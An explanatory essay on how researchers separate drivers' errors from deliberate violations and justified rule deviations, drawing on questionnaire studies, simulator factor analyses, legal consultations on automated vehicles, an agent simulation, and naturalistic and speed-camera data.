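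The Manchester group's formula, as PACTS records it, was "violation + error = catastrophe", meaning that a violation leads to a crash when combined with an error, not on its own. Reason gives the example of driving at 100 mph. The speed need not be hazardous in itself, but the driver may become over-confident about judging speed and distance, and at 100 mph a misjudgement can be fatal.

The contrast between violations and errors looked weaker once more studies were available. In 2010 de Winter and Dodou pooled the published results and found that violations had a correlation of .13 with self-reported accidents, and errors .10. De Winter, Dodou and Stanton's 2015 review updated these figures and added other outcomes:

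| Outcome | Violations | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported accidents, all studies | .13 | .09 |
| Self-reported accidents, 975 drivers over four surveys | .24 | .19 |
| Accidents in police, state or company records | .04 | −.03 |
| Recorded speed | .24 | −.08 |

The first row covers more than 57,000 drivers for violations and 66,000 for errors, so chance is not a likely explanation for the correlations. They are small partly because accidents are rare. De Winter and colleagues simulated 5 million drivers, some much more accident-prone than others. They found that even a perfect measure of accident-proneness could reach a correlation of only

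r = √(m / (m + k))

where m is the average number of accidents per driver and k depends on how much drivers differ. With k = 1, the value for the spread they assumed, and 0.5 accidents per driver, which is typical of three years of self-reports, the ceiling is .58. With 0.16, typical of official records, it is .37. Collecting more accidents per driver should therefore raise the correlations, and it did when the researchers combined the four surveys. Still, .13 is modest even against a ceiling of .58.

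The same review suggests why Parker and colleagues found no effect of errors in 1995. Drivers who report many violations also tend to report many errors; among the 975, the two scores correlated at .52. When de Winter and colleagues used both scores, along with age, sex and mileage, to predict accidents, violations remained a clear predictor and errors added little. Some of the apparent link between errors and accidents may be due to violations.

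Alternatively, drivers may be bad at counting their errors. De Winter and colleagues cite studies in which unintentional error contributed to about half of all crashes. They also point out that new drivers' accident risk falls steeply in the first few years, while their DBQ error scores stay roughly the same. People often don't notice an error or soon forget it, whereas they generally know that they speed. If that is right, the 1995 result partly reflects what drivers remember, and a developer couldn't use drivers' answers to work out how many of the 650 unlawful passes at the invented junction were errors.

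Anders af Wåhlberg and others object more broadly that the same person reports both the violations and the accidents. People who are frank or have good memories will report more of both, even if violations and accidents are unrelated. People who drive a lot also have more opportunities for both. In *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as accident predictor*, af Wåhlberg, Barraclough and Freeman (2015) reanalysed the earlier studies along with many unpublished results. The correlations were much larger for self-reported accidents than for recorded ones, and they shrank when researchers took account of how much people drove. Af Wåhlberg and his colleagues concluded that the true correlation for violations is probably very close to zero, and below .07.

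De Winter and colleagues had seen a draft of that analysis and added several of its results to their own. They found no sign that journals had favoured large effects, and among the 975 drivers the link between violations and accidents remained after adjusting for age, sex and mileage. They regard the evidence from recorded accidents as weak because it comes from only seven samples, several of them small. In one, fewer than 4% of the motorcyclists had a crash on police records. This is a fair defence of the questionnaire, but it doesn't solve the problem that some respondents are franker or more forgetful than others. Both correlations, .13 and .05, are also too weak to identify which drivers will crash.

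A newer study of cyclists has the same weakness, because the riders reported their crashes themselves. *Adaptation and Validity of the Chinese Version of the Bicycle Rider Behaviour Questionnaire* (2026) reports that violations were still associated with crashes among the 482 riders after adjustment for age, sex, education and cycling experience.

The last row of the table is more useful for telling errors from violations, because the drivers did not report their own speeds. Drivers who reported more violations drove faster, both on real roads and in simulators, but those who reported more errors did not. The largest study measured the speeds of 5,047 drivers on the road without their knowing, and found a correlation of .23. The violation score is therefore related to how people drive, but only weakly, since a correlation of .24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in speed. The score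 also describes a person's general tendency, so it can't show whether that person saw a particular sign on a particular day. Researchers are still working out how far to trust self-reports. *Validity of self-reported driving: It all depends on how and when you ask* (2026) compares DBQ scores with real-world driving over time.

### What most drivers do and what they accept

Reason found that people who speed sometimes feel they are only conforming to the local traffic. He lists "Everyone does it" as one of the excuses. It may well be accurate, but it conflates a *descriptive norm*, which is what most people do, with an *injunctive norm*, which is what people think one ought to do.

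Suppose a developer records 1,000 cars in a 60 km/h zone and finds that 700 were going about 70. The descriptive norm on this road is to break the limit by 10. One possible reason is that local people think the limit is too low and don't object to 70. Another is that nearly all of them want traffic to keep to 60, but drivers are in a hurry and the police never come. The recordings would be the same in both cases, so the developer couldn't tell which reason is right by recording another 10,000 cars.

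People can object to something that many of them do. Bicycle Colorado filmed junctions because local people had complained about safety there, and some of those people may have rolled through the stop signs themselves.

Rare behaviour may still be permitted. Only 10 of the 1,000 drivers at the invented junction passed the sign on a police officer's signal, and all 10 were right to do so.

One way to find out about injunctive norms is to ask drivers what they believe other people approve of. The theory of planned behaviour calls this belief the subjective norm, so Parker and colleagues were in effect asking 881 drivers about injunctive norms as they saw them. The question needs to specify whose approval counts, because drivers expected some of the six reference groups to approve of a violation and others to disapprove. Reason thinks violations decline with age partly because older drivers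 care about the opinions of people who generally don't condone them. A young man who speeds to impress his friends may be following the injunctive norm of everyone in the car, while the people crossing the road in front of him hold a different one.

The law is a third standard. If everyone on the road with the 60 limit accepted 70, driving at 70 would match both the descriptive and the injunctive norm but still be illegal. A developer would then have to choose whether the car should follow the limit or the local norms, and could not decide this from recordings of traffic.

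## Justified deviations from rules

The ten drivers at the invented junction who followed a police officer's signal drove past the stop sign on purpose, just as the 620 impatient drivers did. Reason's kinds of violation describe why people depart from rules, but not whether they should. In 1998 Reason, Parker and Lawton published a classification that covers both compliance and violation, and in which either can be wrong. Reason explains in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* that neither is good or bad in itself. The judgement depends on whether the rule suits the situation and whether the person follows it. The table gives examples from driving.

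| | The driver follows the rule | The driver does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule suits the situation | Correct compliance: stopping at the sign | Incorrect violation: rolling through to save time |
| The rule does not suit the situation | Mistaken compliance: stopping at the sign while an officer waves traffic on | Correct violation: driving on at the officer's signal |
| No rule covers the situation | Not applicable | Improvisation, which may be correct or mistaken: finding a way past an overturned lorry |

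The full classification has 12 varieties because it also distinguishes acts by whether they satisfy the person's own goals and whether the person means to cause trouble. Waiting at a temporary red light beside roadworks when the road ahead is clear is correct but annoying. Someone who rightly breaks an unsuitable rule may still feel uneasy about it. People can also follow rules in order to cause trouble. British train crews in dispute with their employer "worked to rule" by taking every break they were due, which left trains in the wrong places all over the country.

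Reason's main example of mistaken compliance is the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, a gas line exploded on this oil and gas platform. The emergency procedures required everyone to gather in the galley area, towards the top. More than an hour later, a fireball engulfed that area, and most of the people who had followed the procedures died. Some divers ignored the instruction, went down to the bottom of the platform and used a rope and a ladder to reach a rescue boat. Training an AI only on the compliant behaviour from that night would teach it to go to the galley.

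A good outcome, such as the divers' survival, doesn't prove that a deviation was correct. Reason admits that in war usually only the outcome decides whether it was. Nelson, for example, ignored an order to disengage at the Battle of Copenhagen and won. For dangerous work, however, Reason judges correctness by how accurately the person perceived the hazard, and he distinguishes correct performance from "merely successful" performance. A driver who goes through a red light without looking and meets no traffic has been lucky, and stopping at red lights is still a good rule.

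### Work as written and work as done

Safety researchers distinguish the work that procedures describe from the work people actually do, and the two can differ widely. Reason cites a survey of 4,000 people at a petrochemical plant in north-west England, in which only 58% had the procedures open in front of them while they worked. For jobs critical to safety or quality, 80% of respondents used procedures, but only 30% used them when solving problems and 10% during maintenance. Instead, 56% of operators and 51% of managers used "black books", private notes on how to do the job that workers pass on to newcomers.

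Hale and Borys (2023), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, describe two views of this gap. In the first, experts write rules that limit what workers may do, and managers should suppress violations as bad behaviour. In the second, the workers are the experts, and they work out rules locally and keep adapting them.

The reasons people give for departing from rules suggest that each view is right in some cases. Some of the petrochemical workers said the job would not get done if they followed the procedures exactly. *Bending The Rules* (Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, 2016) likewise lists the expectation of having to bend the rules among the main reasons for violations. Other workers at the plant did not know that a procedure existed, assumed they knew what was in it, or preferred to rely on their own skill. Only the workers who said the job would not get done were complaining about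 the procedures themselves. A developer who finds that skilled people routinely depart from a rule therefore has reason to check the rule, but not yet to have an AI copy the departure.

### What makes a deviation justified

People who judge whether a deviation was justified usually apply three tests. Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, phrase them roughly as follows, for software agents that have to decide whether to break a traffic rule:

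- **Necessity:** would following the rule cause real harm?
- **Proportionality:** is the proposed violation as small as possible?
- **No compliant alternative:** is there really no way to get the same result within the rules?

In ordinary use, proportionality also requires the harm avoided to outweigh the harm risked. Suppose a child runs into the road and the driver can't stop in time. Swerving onto an empty pavement passes all three tests, but swerving into a group of people there fails the proportionality test. If braking would have been enough, swerving would not be justified, because the driver had a lawful alternative.

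In a 2018 consultation paper on automated vehicles, the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, public bodies that recommend changes to the law, point out that driving on a footpath is an offence under the Road Traffic Act 1988, but that a court may not convict a driver who proves that the purpose was to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. There is very little case law on what this exception covers, mainly because prosecutors bring only the cases they consider appropriate. Drivers who use a footpath and are not prosecuted may therefore have acted lawfully, or they may have committed an offence that the authorities chose not to pursue.

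A justified act is also different from an excused one, and from one explained afterwards with a made-up reason. Suppose three drivers each put two wheels on the kerb. The first is justified, because the driver is letting an ambulance through a narrow street. The second driver mistakes the flashing lights of a recovery truck for an ambulance's. This driver had no good reason to mount the kerb, but most people would excuse an honest mistake. The third stops there to buy coffee and, when a traffic warden appears, claims to have been letting an ambulance past.

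An AI should copy the first driver, but only when an ambulance needs the space. It should learn the second driver's aim of making way for ambulances, but not copy the act. It should not copy the third driver. Asking the drivers won't reliably separate them, because all three will mention an ambulance. Better evidence is whether there was a siren, whether the driver moved over as it approached, and whether the car returned to the road once the ambulance had gone.

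### Pavements, speed limits and crowds

A human driver can decide whether to mount the kerb when the ambulance arrives, but the developer of an automated vehicle has to settle in advance how the vehicle will decide. The Law Commissions therefore asked the public whether such a vehicle should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit, or "edge through" pedestrians, so that anyone who did not move would face some chance of injury. The Law Commissions later published an analysis of the answers:

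| Should an automated vehicle be able to … | People and organisations answering | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass? | 124 | 70 |
| mount the pavement to avoid a collision? | 124 | 64 |
| mount the pavement to keep traffic flowing? | 124 | 46 |
| exceed the speed limit within the police's tolerance? | 123 | about 60 |
| edge through pedestrians? | 125 | about 30 |

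Supporters of mounting the pavement mostly argued that an automated vehicle should have the same options as a human driver. Opponents often pointed to better alternatives. Transport Systems Catapult, a research centre, said that swerving would very rarely be the best response on urban roads with a 30 mph limit, and the Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation said it was often best to brake firmly. For emergency vehicles, the motor industry's trade body accepted mounting the pavement as a last resort, but expected it to become unnecessary once ambulances could send a signal to the cars ahead. If that happens, today's recordings of drivers making way for ambulances will contain deviations that are justified now but would not be for a car that receives the signal.

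The argument for edging through pedestrians comes from game theory. Charles Fox, who studies how automated vehicles and pedestrians interact, argued that a vehicle known to be completely safe would make no progress because people would learn to step in front of it every time, so there must be some small probability that it will not yield. In one trial, pedestrians knowingly obstructed automated minibuses about once every three hours. Many respondents found Fox's idea shocking, and several worried about pedestrians who are blind, deaf or unable to move quickly. The Law Commissions add that the people blocking the road might have gathered around a casualty. Edging forward might be acceptable on a busy shopping street but clearly not in that case, and it may be hard for a vehicle to distinguish the two crowds.

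Opinion also depended on who was answering. The motoring organisation RAC polled 2,201 motorists about letting automated vehicles exceed the speed limit within the police's tolerance. It found 85% in favour when this was in the interests of safety, 75% to avoid braking sharply at a lower limit, and 68% to maintain traffic flow. In a small poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 28 people, or 80% of those who answered, said automated vehicles should never mount the pavement. The questions differed, so the figures can't be compared directly, but motorists would gain time from speeding, while pedestrians would bear much of the risk from vehicles mounting the pavement.

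After seeing the answers, the Law Commissions concluded that nobody could write a digital highway code with a precise rule for every situation. They suggested a forum where developers and regulators would discuss how road rules apply to automated vehicles. This suggestion became Recommendation 31 in the list that the UK government reprinted in *Connected and automated mobility 2025*.

In June 2026 the UK government consulted on draft safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The first principle in *Automated vehicles* (2026) is that these vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code. It includes no exception for emergencies, although other principles require vehicles to respond to instructions from the emergency services and to take "contextually appropriate action" to avoid harm. The draft doesn't explain what a vehicle should do if avoiding harm means breaking a traffic law.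 According to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026), the consultation ran until 9 September, and the final principles are due to go before Parliament in 2027.

The draft also says that data from human drivers used to judge whether a vehicle travels safely should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and "follow traffic rules". The principle doesn't mention training data, but a developer who chose training data by the same standard would exclude many errors and deliberate violations. A developer who applied the standard to each act instead of each driver would also exclude cases like the driver who mounted the kerb for the ambulance, and the vehicle would have fewer examples of how to do this safely.

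### Passing a parked van

Suppose a van has stopped in a lane with a solid white line on its right, and the car behind can pass only by crossing the line. The Law Commissions mention Singapore's 2019 guidance for automated vehicles, which gives the similar example of crossing double white lines to overtake an illegally parked car. The guidance ranks road rules by importance, with safety as the primary objective and traffic flow as the secondary one.

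Whether the car is justified in crossing the line to pass the van depends on details that a recording may not include. If the van's driver is unloading a parcel and will leave in a minute, waiting does no real harm, so crossing is not necessary. If the driver has locked the van and gone to lunch, waiting will block the street for an hour, but the car could still turn round and take another route unless there is traffic behind it. For crossing to be proportionate, the car must move slowly, go over the line no further than it has to, and return as soon as it has passed the van. If the line is there because a bend hides oncoming traffic, the risk of a head-on collision easily outweighs an hour's delay.

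A strict necessity test would often forbid crossing even on a straight, empty road, because a delay is hardly a "real harm". Many people would consider that absurd. A developer can lower the standard so that a long delay counts as harm, or ask for the rule to include an exception for stationary vehicles. With that exception, a driver who crosses carefully is following the rule. Whether an act counts as a justified deviation or as compliance can therefore depend on how fully the rule is written.

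### Speeding to match traffic

An American experiment that the Law Commissions describe suggests that speed limits are no easier to put into code than a judgement about a parked van. A person drove for just over an hour while a computer recorded the speed, and 52 programmers then wrote software to count the speeding offences in the record. Some were told to follow the letter of the law and others its intent. Their counts ranged from 0 to 932, largely because the programmers chose different tolerances and different ways of deciding when one offence ended and the next began.

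British police guidelines have a tolerance too. In broad terms, a driver gets a fixed penalty only at or above

1.1 × limit + 2 mph

which comes to 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. The Crown Prosecution Service told the Law Commissions that this concerns enforcement and does not permit anyone to drive above the limit. Transport Systems Catapult warned that if automated vehicles could use the tolerance, it would become the new limit, because manufacturers would compete to make their cars attractive.

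Suppose the limit is 60 km/h and most of the traffic is doing 70. A driver might argue that staying at 60 is dangerous because faster cars will keep coming up behind. Transport Canada gave this some support, saying that research had found differences in speed between vehicles to be a significant factor in speed-related collisions. It considered going 5 to 10 km/h over the limit arguably reasonable in mixed traffic. The insurer Zurich pointed to the A9 in Scotland, where safety improved after the limit for heavy goods vehicles rose from 40 to 50 mph. That may show that smaller differences in speed are safer, but the lorries were obeying a new limit, so it is weak evidence about the safety of breaking one.

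On the opposing side, John Parkin, a professor at the University of the West of England, pointed out that a faster vehicle has less time to react and more energy in a collision. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 70 has (70/60)² ≈ 1.36 times the energy of the same car at 60. This extra energy matters most to a pedestrian. The two sides are partly talking about different crashes, since matching traffic might reduce the risk of a car hitting another from behind but make a collision with a pedestrian more severe. Which effect is larger presumably depends on the road.

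The safety argument for matching the speed of traffic is stronger on a motorway without pedestrians than on a shopping street. Even on the motorway, the driver can usually stay within the law by keeping to the slow lane. Drivers who were going to speed anyway can also use the safety argument, but somebody who does 70 on the same road when it is empty isn't doing it to match traffic.

### When people accept rule-breaking

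In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) tested people's judgments about the rule against jumping a queue. They chose this rule because nearly everybody knows it and its exceptions. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed attention checks. Each participant read short stories set in a deli, at an airport security check or in a queue for a bathroom. In one story, a customer who is already eating soup drops the spoon and needs another.

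The researchers expected people to accept that, and also to accept someone going to the front for a glass of tap water, but not to buy a soda, even if both would delay the queue equally. They propose that people combine their knowledge of the rule with two other considerations: whether the benefit to one person outweighs the burden on the others, and what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. Participants therefore also estimated how long each person would delay the queue, how much that person would gain, and what would happen if people could always jump the queue for that reason.

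Another study from the group, which *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) reused to test language models, had 403 participants and added a classroom setting. Its stories varied the delay, how badly off the person wanting to skip the queue would be if they had to wait, and whether they wanted the main service or had already queued for it. For example, a customer who queued and paid for an apple that turned out to be rotten has already waited their turn.

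In the journal version of *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad and colleagues report that a model built on such preferences predicted people's judgements more accurately than standard machine-learning methods. They also explain why exceptions are hard for AI. A system with fixed rules fails when a rule is too general for an unusual case, while a system that learns from examples fails when the exception is unlike anything in its training data.

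Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, tested whether people imagine what the affected parties would agree to. In their story, a stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the mailbox blue or demolishing the house. The offer ranged from $100 to $1 million, and in one version the stranger instead threatened Hank's son with a gun. Each of 360 participants saw one offer and judged ten kinds of damage. Another 100 people estimated how much money an owner would want for each kind. If p is the share of participants who found an act acceptable, the results fitted

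log(p / (1 − p)) = a + 0.136 log(offer) − 0.212 log(compensation)

where a is a constant. People were more willing to accept the act when the offer was larger, and less willing when the owner would want more compensation. A strict rule against touching other people's property would make both numbers zero.

The equation alone doesn't prove that people imagine an agreement, because someone who only added up gains and losses would give similar answers. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers asked how much of the money Hank owed the neighbour. They concluded from this and further experiments that neither rules nor outcomes alone could explain people's judgements.

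However, 59.7% of participants answered as if the rule had no exceptions. Except in the version with the gun, the share who found an act acceptable rarely passed 50%. A system trained on the average judgement would learn a moderate position that many participants don't hold.

These experiments measure what people find acceptable, which Awad and colleagues distinguish from what is right. The stories also gave the exact reason each person broke the rule, whereas someone watching a real queue or junction would have to infer it.

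### Applying the tests in a simulated town

Yehia and colleagues built the three tests into *language model agents*, simulated characters whose decisions come from a language model. Their system, PAVE, runs in a small town made of tiles, with traffic lights, crossings and one-way streets. Before breaking or following a rule, each agent scores the situation from 1 to 100 on five things: the risk of getting caught, how many others nearby are complying, what others would approve of, the benefit of breaking the rule, and its legitimacy. The legitimacy score, ℓ, comes from the three tests. Each agent also has a threshold τ, and the decision follows a simple condition:

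if ℓ < τ, comply

The agent is supposed to break a rule only if the legitimacy score reaches the threshold, no matter how large the benefit of breaking it. The researchers call this a *hard gate*, but it is an instruction in the model's prompt, so the model could in principle ignore it.

In the first scenario, a fire breaks out in a café and eight agents have to cross a junction against a red light to escape. In the second, police officers stand at some of the junctions and hold people back. In the third, two agents are 15 minutes late for a meeting and see other pedestrians cross against the light. The researchers ran each scenario five times and compared PAVE with a version without the gate and with agents that had none of PAVE's parts. The table gives the results with GPT-4o.

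| Share of occasions on which agents … | PAVE | PAVE without the gate | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| broke an unrelated rule during the fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| obeyed the officer | 94% | 78% | 16% |
| crossed on red because they were late | 4% | 39% | 58% |

During the fire, PAVE agents broke the rule that blocked their escape 81% of the time, compared with 12% for the ordinary agents. The PAVE agents had broken no rules before the fire, and they went back to complying soon after leaving the area. The ordinary agents often stood at the red light because they failed to perceive how important the fire was, not out of respect for the rule. Their software rated the importance of events by how socially unusual they were, and it gave the fire an average score of only 29 out of 100.

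Removing the gate made the late pedestrians about ten times as likely to cross on red, which is good evidence that the legitimacy check was preventing such crossings. The researchers removed the gate only with GPT-4o, but they also ran the full system with three other language models, where late agents crossed on red on 5% to 10% of occasions, compared with 46% to 55% for ordinary agents. With the smallest model, GPT-4o mini, agents escaped through the red light on only 62% of occasions and obeyed officers on 71%.

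The scenes were easy to judge, though. A fire that blocks the way out passes all three tests, and being 15 minutes late for a meeting fails them. Yehia and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the rules by hand and did not test disputed reasons or conflicting authorities. A parked van on a solid line, or traffic doing 70 in a 60 zone, would be harder to judge. The software also gave the agents the fire's severity as a number, whereas a real car would have to recognise the danger from its sensors.

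PAVE's threshold is also a weakness if the aim is to justify an act, because it depends on each character's personality. A reckless character needs a weaker reason to break a rule than a cautious one does. That makes sense in a simulation of how people behave, but a driver's liking for risk doesn't improve their reason for driving through a red light.

The researchers also count it as a success when agents obey an officer who holds them back during the fire, even if their own legitimacy score favours going. This is usually sensible, because the officer may know more than they do. But the workers in the galley on Piper Alpha were following instructions too, and no simulated scene includes an officer who is wrong.

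## Telling errors from violations by watching driving

Practice may correct a learner driver's errors, but violations require a change of attitude. An automated instructor in a driving simulator therefore has to tell the two apart from the pupil's driving alone. For this purpose, de Winter, Wieringa and colleagues (2007), in *Violations and errors during simulation-based driver training*, tried to separate errors from violations in learner drivers' records.

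They name three obstacles. First, a computer can't observe a person's intentions directly. Second, there is no agreed standard of normal driving to measure deviations against. Traffic law doesn't provide one, because it treats people's actions as deliberate. Driving through a red light is a violation even if the driver never saw the light. Third, one act can be both an error and a violation, as when somebody speeds deliberately and misjudges the risk.

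Rothengatter had suggested two ways around the problem. The first, treating every deviation as intentional, would wrongly count the 30 drivers who missed the stop sign as violators. The second was to treat a deviation as intentional only if it is normal for particular drivers. De Winter and his co-authors likewise looked for patterns across many drivers instead of inferring intentions from single acts.

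### What 520 learners did in a simulator

The records came from 46 simulators at 42 Dutch driving schools. Of 2,530 learners, the researchers analysed the 520 who had finished all 15 lessons in the standard order, which included 5 hours and 45 minutes of driving. The software set 20 tasks, such as keeping to the speed limit on a motorway or stopping at a stop sign, and marked each attempt as a success or as a failure for one of 52 reasons. If an attempt failed for several reasons, the software kept only the first on a fixed list, so an act that was both an error and a violation got a single label.

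The researchers counted how often each learner failed for each reason. They then used factor analysis, which groups the counts much as the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire studies grouped answers, but explains them by a few underlying tendencies. With two tendencies, the model is

xᵢⱼ = aⱼvᵢ + bⱼeᵢ + uᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is learner i's count for reason j, rescaled so that all reasons have the same average and spread. The learner's scores on the two factors are vᵢ and eᵢ, and uᵢⱼ is the part of xᵢⱼ that the factors don't explain. The weights aⱼ and bⱼ are called *loadings*. Because the researchers kept the factors uncorrelated, the square of a loading is the share of that count's variation that the factor explains.

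| Reason for failure | Loading on "violations" | Loading on "errors" |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 km/h too fast on a motorway | .72 | .06 |
| Moving the clutch pedal too quickly when changing gear | .68 | −.09 |
| Less than one second behind the next car on a motorway | .62 | −.01 |
| Too fast near a junction, with no need to stop | .43 | .28 |
| Approaching a red light too fast | .09 | .24 |
| More than 1.40 m from the centre of the lane | .01 | .45 |

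De Winter and his co-authors called the two factors "violations" and "errors" because these resembled the groups in the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, and they acknowledge that they relied on the questionnaire results to do so. The study therefore separated two patterns without questioning the 520 learners, but it named them using answers that other researchers had collected from drivers.

Approaching a red light too fast loaded mainly on the error factor, although it would usually be a violation. The researchers explain that the simulated traffic lights were hard to see and often disappeared behind the projected rear-view mirror. If they are right, the fast approaches were mostly failures to see the light rather than deliberate violations.

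The two factors explained only 11.9% of the total variation (7.35% for violations and 4.52% for errors). Leaving out 34 reasons that were only weakly related to any others would raise the total to 25.3%. One statistical test indicated eight factors, but the researchers found that solution hard to interpret. They kept the two factors they were interested in, which another test supported.

### Intent or hurry

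The study did not measure intention, so the violation factor may measure hurry instead of deliberate rule-breaking. The clutch result suggests this. The software recorded a failure when the pedal moved faster than twice its full travel per second. A learner probably wouldn't break that rule on purpose, but would often break it when in a hurry.

The researchers also scored each learner on how quickly they completed their tasks, and this speed score correlated with the violation score at .71. The two scores are linked partly because the researchers counted failures instead of calculating the share of attempts that failed. Fast learners attempted more tasks in the same training time, so they had more opportunities to fail.

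Men had more of the failures that loaded on the violation factor and women had more of those that loaded on the error factor, which matches the questionnaire results. The researchers take this as support for their labels. But men also scored 1.06 standard deviations higher than women on speed, compared with 0.83 higher on violations, so the same pattern could appear if men were in more of a hurry.

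What happened with practice is better evidence that two separate processes were at work. On a winding road where the software controlled the speed, learners strayed from the centre of the lane less and less often. The rate of these errors after time t followed

f(t) = F₀tᵇ

with b below zero. Each doubling of practice time reduced the rate to about 72% of its earlier value for men and 75% for women. In another exercise, learners repeatedly drove away and stopped at their own pace. They sped up as they practised, and their clutch failures per minute increased. Practice made the learners better at controlling the car, but it also made them quicker.

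A learner who is in a hurry may also be speeding deliberately. The automated instructor gave feedback, so a learner who kept speeding on the motorway had probably been told about it, which suggests intent. But the speed signs were also hard to see, so the speeding may still have been an error.

The violation factor seems to measure something lasting. *Predicting self-reported violations among novice license drivers using pre-license simulator measures* followed up 321 simulator-trained drivers after an average of 3.4 years. Those who had driven faster and committed more violations in the simulator reported more violations on the road, even after adjustment for age, gender, mileage and education. Either a lasting disregard for rules or a lasting liking for speed would explain this.

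### From a tendency to a single act

Like questionnaire scores, factor scores describe a driver's general tendency, but a developer has to decide how to treat individual acts. The violation factor accounts for .72² ≈ 52% of the variation in how often learners sped on the motorway. For red lights, both factors together account for only about 7%. Reason and his colleagues wrote in 1990 that the distinction between errors and violations is clearer when comparing groups than when studying individuals.

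Factor analysis also depends on differences between drivers. If all drivers rolled through a certain stop sign equally often, their counts would hardly vary, and the analysis would not detect the habit even if it was deliberate.

Evidence about the act itself can help, but it has to be strong when one kind is much rarer than the other. Suppose that 80% of the 30 drivers who missed the sign at the invented junction brake hard just after the line, when they realise what they have done. Suppose that 10% of the 620 deliberate violators also brake hard there, because they see a car coming. That makes 24 errors and 62 violations, so the probability that a driver who braked hard had made an error is

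24 / (24 + 62) ≈ 28%

Without the braking data, the developer would have put the chance of an error at 30 in 650, or about 5%. Hard braking makes an error more likely, but most of the drivers who braked hard still rolled through on purpose.

### Real drivers on video

In a *naturalistic driving study*, researchers fit volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors and record their ordinary trips. The American study SHRP2 recorded how roughly 3,200 people in six states drove and where they looked. *Developing a Taxonomy of Human Errors and Violations that Lead to Crashes* (Khattak, Ahmad and colleagues, 2020) used 9,593 excerpts from these recordings, for which trained coders had labelled the driver's behaviour. The table shows the most common labels and the share of excerpts with each.

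| Label | Ordinary driving (7,589) | Near-crashes (1,331) | Crashes (673) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition error, such as inattention | 0.22% | 34.03% | 38.63% |
| Decision error | 2.69% | 13.82% | 34.32% |
| Violation | 5.56% | 10.74% | 9.06% |
| No error or violation | 90.12% | 38.69% | 7.13% |

Recognition errors appear to be 176 times as common in crashes as in ordinary driving, but part of the difference comes from how the errors were coded. Coders recorded a recognition error when the driver had not been paying proper attention just before a dangerous event, and ordinary driving contains no such event. A driver who looked at a phone on an empty road could easily be recorded as making no error. Most of the crashes were also minor, and 40% were low-risk tyre strikes, such as clipping a kerb.

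Video gives coders evidence that a position log lacks, but it doesn't show what the driver intended. Khattak and colleagues describe violations as intentional in their summary, but their definition allows violations at junctions to be unintentional. A driver who missed a stop sign could therefore get the same label as one who ignored it.

### Checking traffic against written rules

Researchers can process far more driving if a computer checks it against the rules. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, translated parts of German traffic law into logical formulas of the form

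always (premise ⇒ conclusion)

The premise describes when the rule applies, including any exceptions. For instance, the ban on overtaking on the right does not apply to a car in an acceleration lane. When the researchers ran the formulas on recorded traffic, vehicles followed too closely about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. Roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind.

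These figures depend on how the researchers wrote the rules. They found many more unsafe distances than an earlier study, which they attribute to their allowance for the driver's reaction time. They also suggest that a violation rate close to 100% would probably mean that the formula was wrong. A driver can also break the formal rule for a moment without doing anything, because another car has cut in front.

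Some violations that appear in driving data never happened. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, examined four datasets for developing self-driving systems. In one of them, some speeds reached almost 100 metres per second (360 km/h), which the researchers attributed to noise in the data. They also counted any speed above 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) as speeding, which would include lawful driving on faster roads.

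Kurenkov and colleagues recommend filtering noise and undesirable behaviour out of some datasets. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules* (2022) found frequent departures from speed limits and proposes using the distribution of human behaviour to make self-driving cars more human-like. Filtering out every departure would remove justified deviations along with errors and violations, while imitating the distribution would keep all three.

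### Slowing down for the camera

Some drivers slow down for a speed camera and accelerate again after passing it. Researchers call this *kangaroo driving*. It is some of the best evidence of intent a recording can contain, because drivers who don't realise they are speeding have no reason to time their braking this way.

*Discovering Speed Changes of Vehicles from Audio Data* describes observations of more than 6,000 drivers at 50 cameras in Poland. Where the limit was 50 km/h, drivers drove at 90 to 95 km/h about a kilometre before the camera. They braked hard about 450 metres before it, kept to 50 for only about 100 metres on either side, and then accelerated.

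Malekpour, Azadnajafabad and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of fixed speed cameras on Iranian taxi drivers*, tracked 214 taxis as they passed cameras 93,160 times. They found kangaroo driving, which is slowing down for a camera and speeding up after it, in 30.2% of passes between cities and 8.0% of passes within them. On a city highway with a camera roughly every 3.5 km, the rate was 2.9%, compared with 11.5% elsewhere in the city. But they identified kangaroo driving by comparing acceleration before and after the camera, without checking whether the taxi ever exceeded the limit, so some of these drivers may have been slowing from one legal speed to another.

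Averages can hide differences between drivers. *Impact of Speed Limit Enforcement Cameras on Speed Behavior*, a study of 13 drivers in Curitiba, Brazil, found an average speed reduction of 0.69 km/h near cameras. That average could result from a few drivers braking hard while many didn't react at all.

A camera may also remind a driver of a limit they had forgotten. *Voronoi-Based Heuristic Algorithms for Speed Camera Location Considering Area-Wide Influence* (Fuenzalida de Regil, Yushimito and Moreno, 2026) cites a finding that warnings from the navigation app Waze cut the share of drivers speeding from 23.4% to 19.8%. Presumably, some of those who slowed down had not noticed their speed. Speeding up again after the camera is therefore better evidence of intent than slowing down before it.

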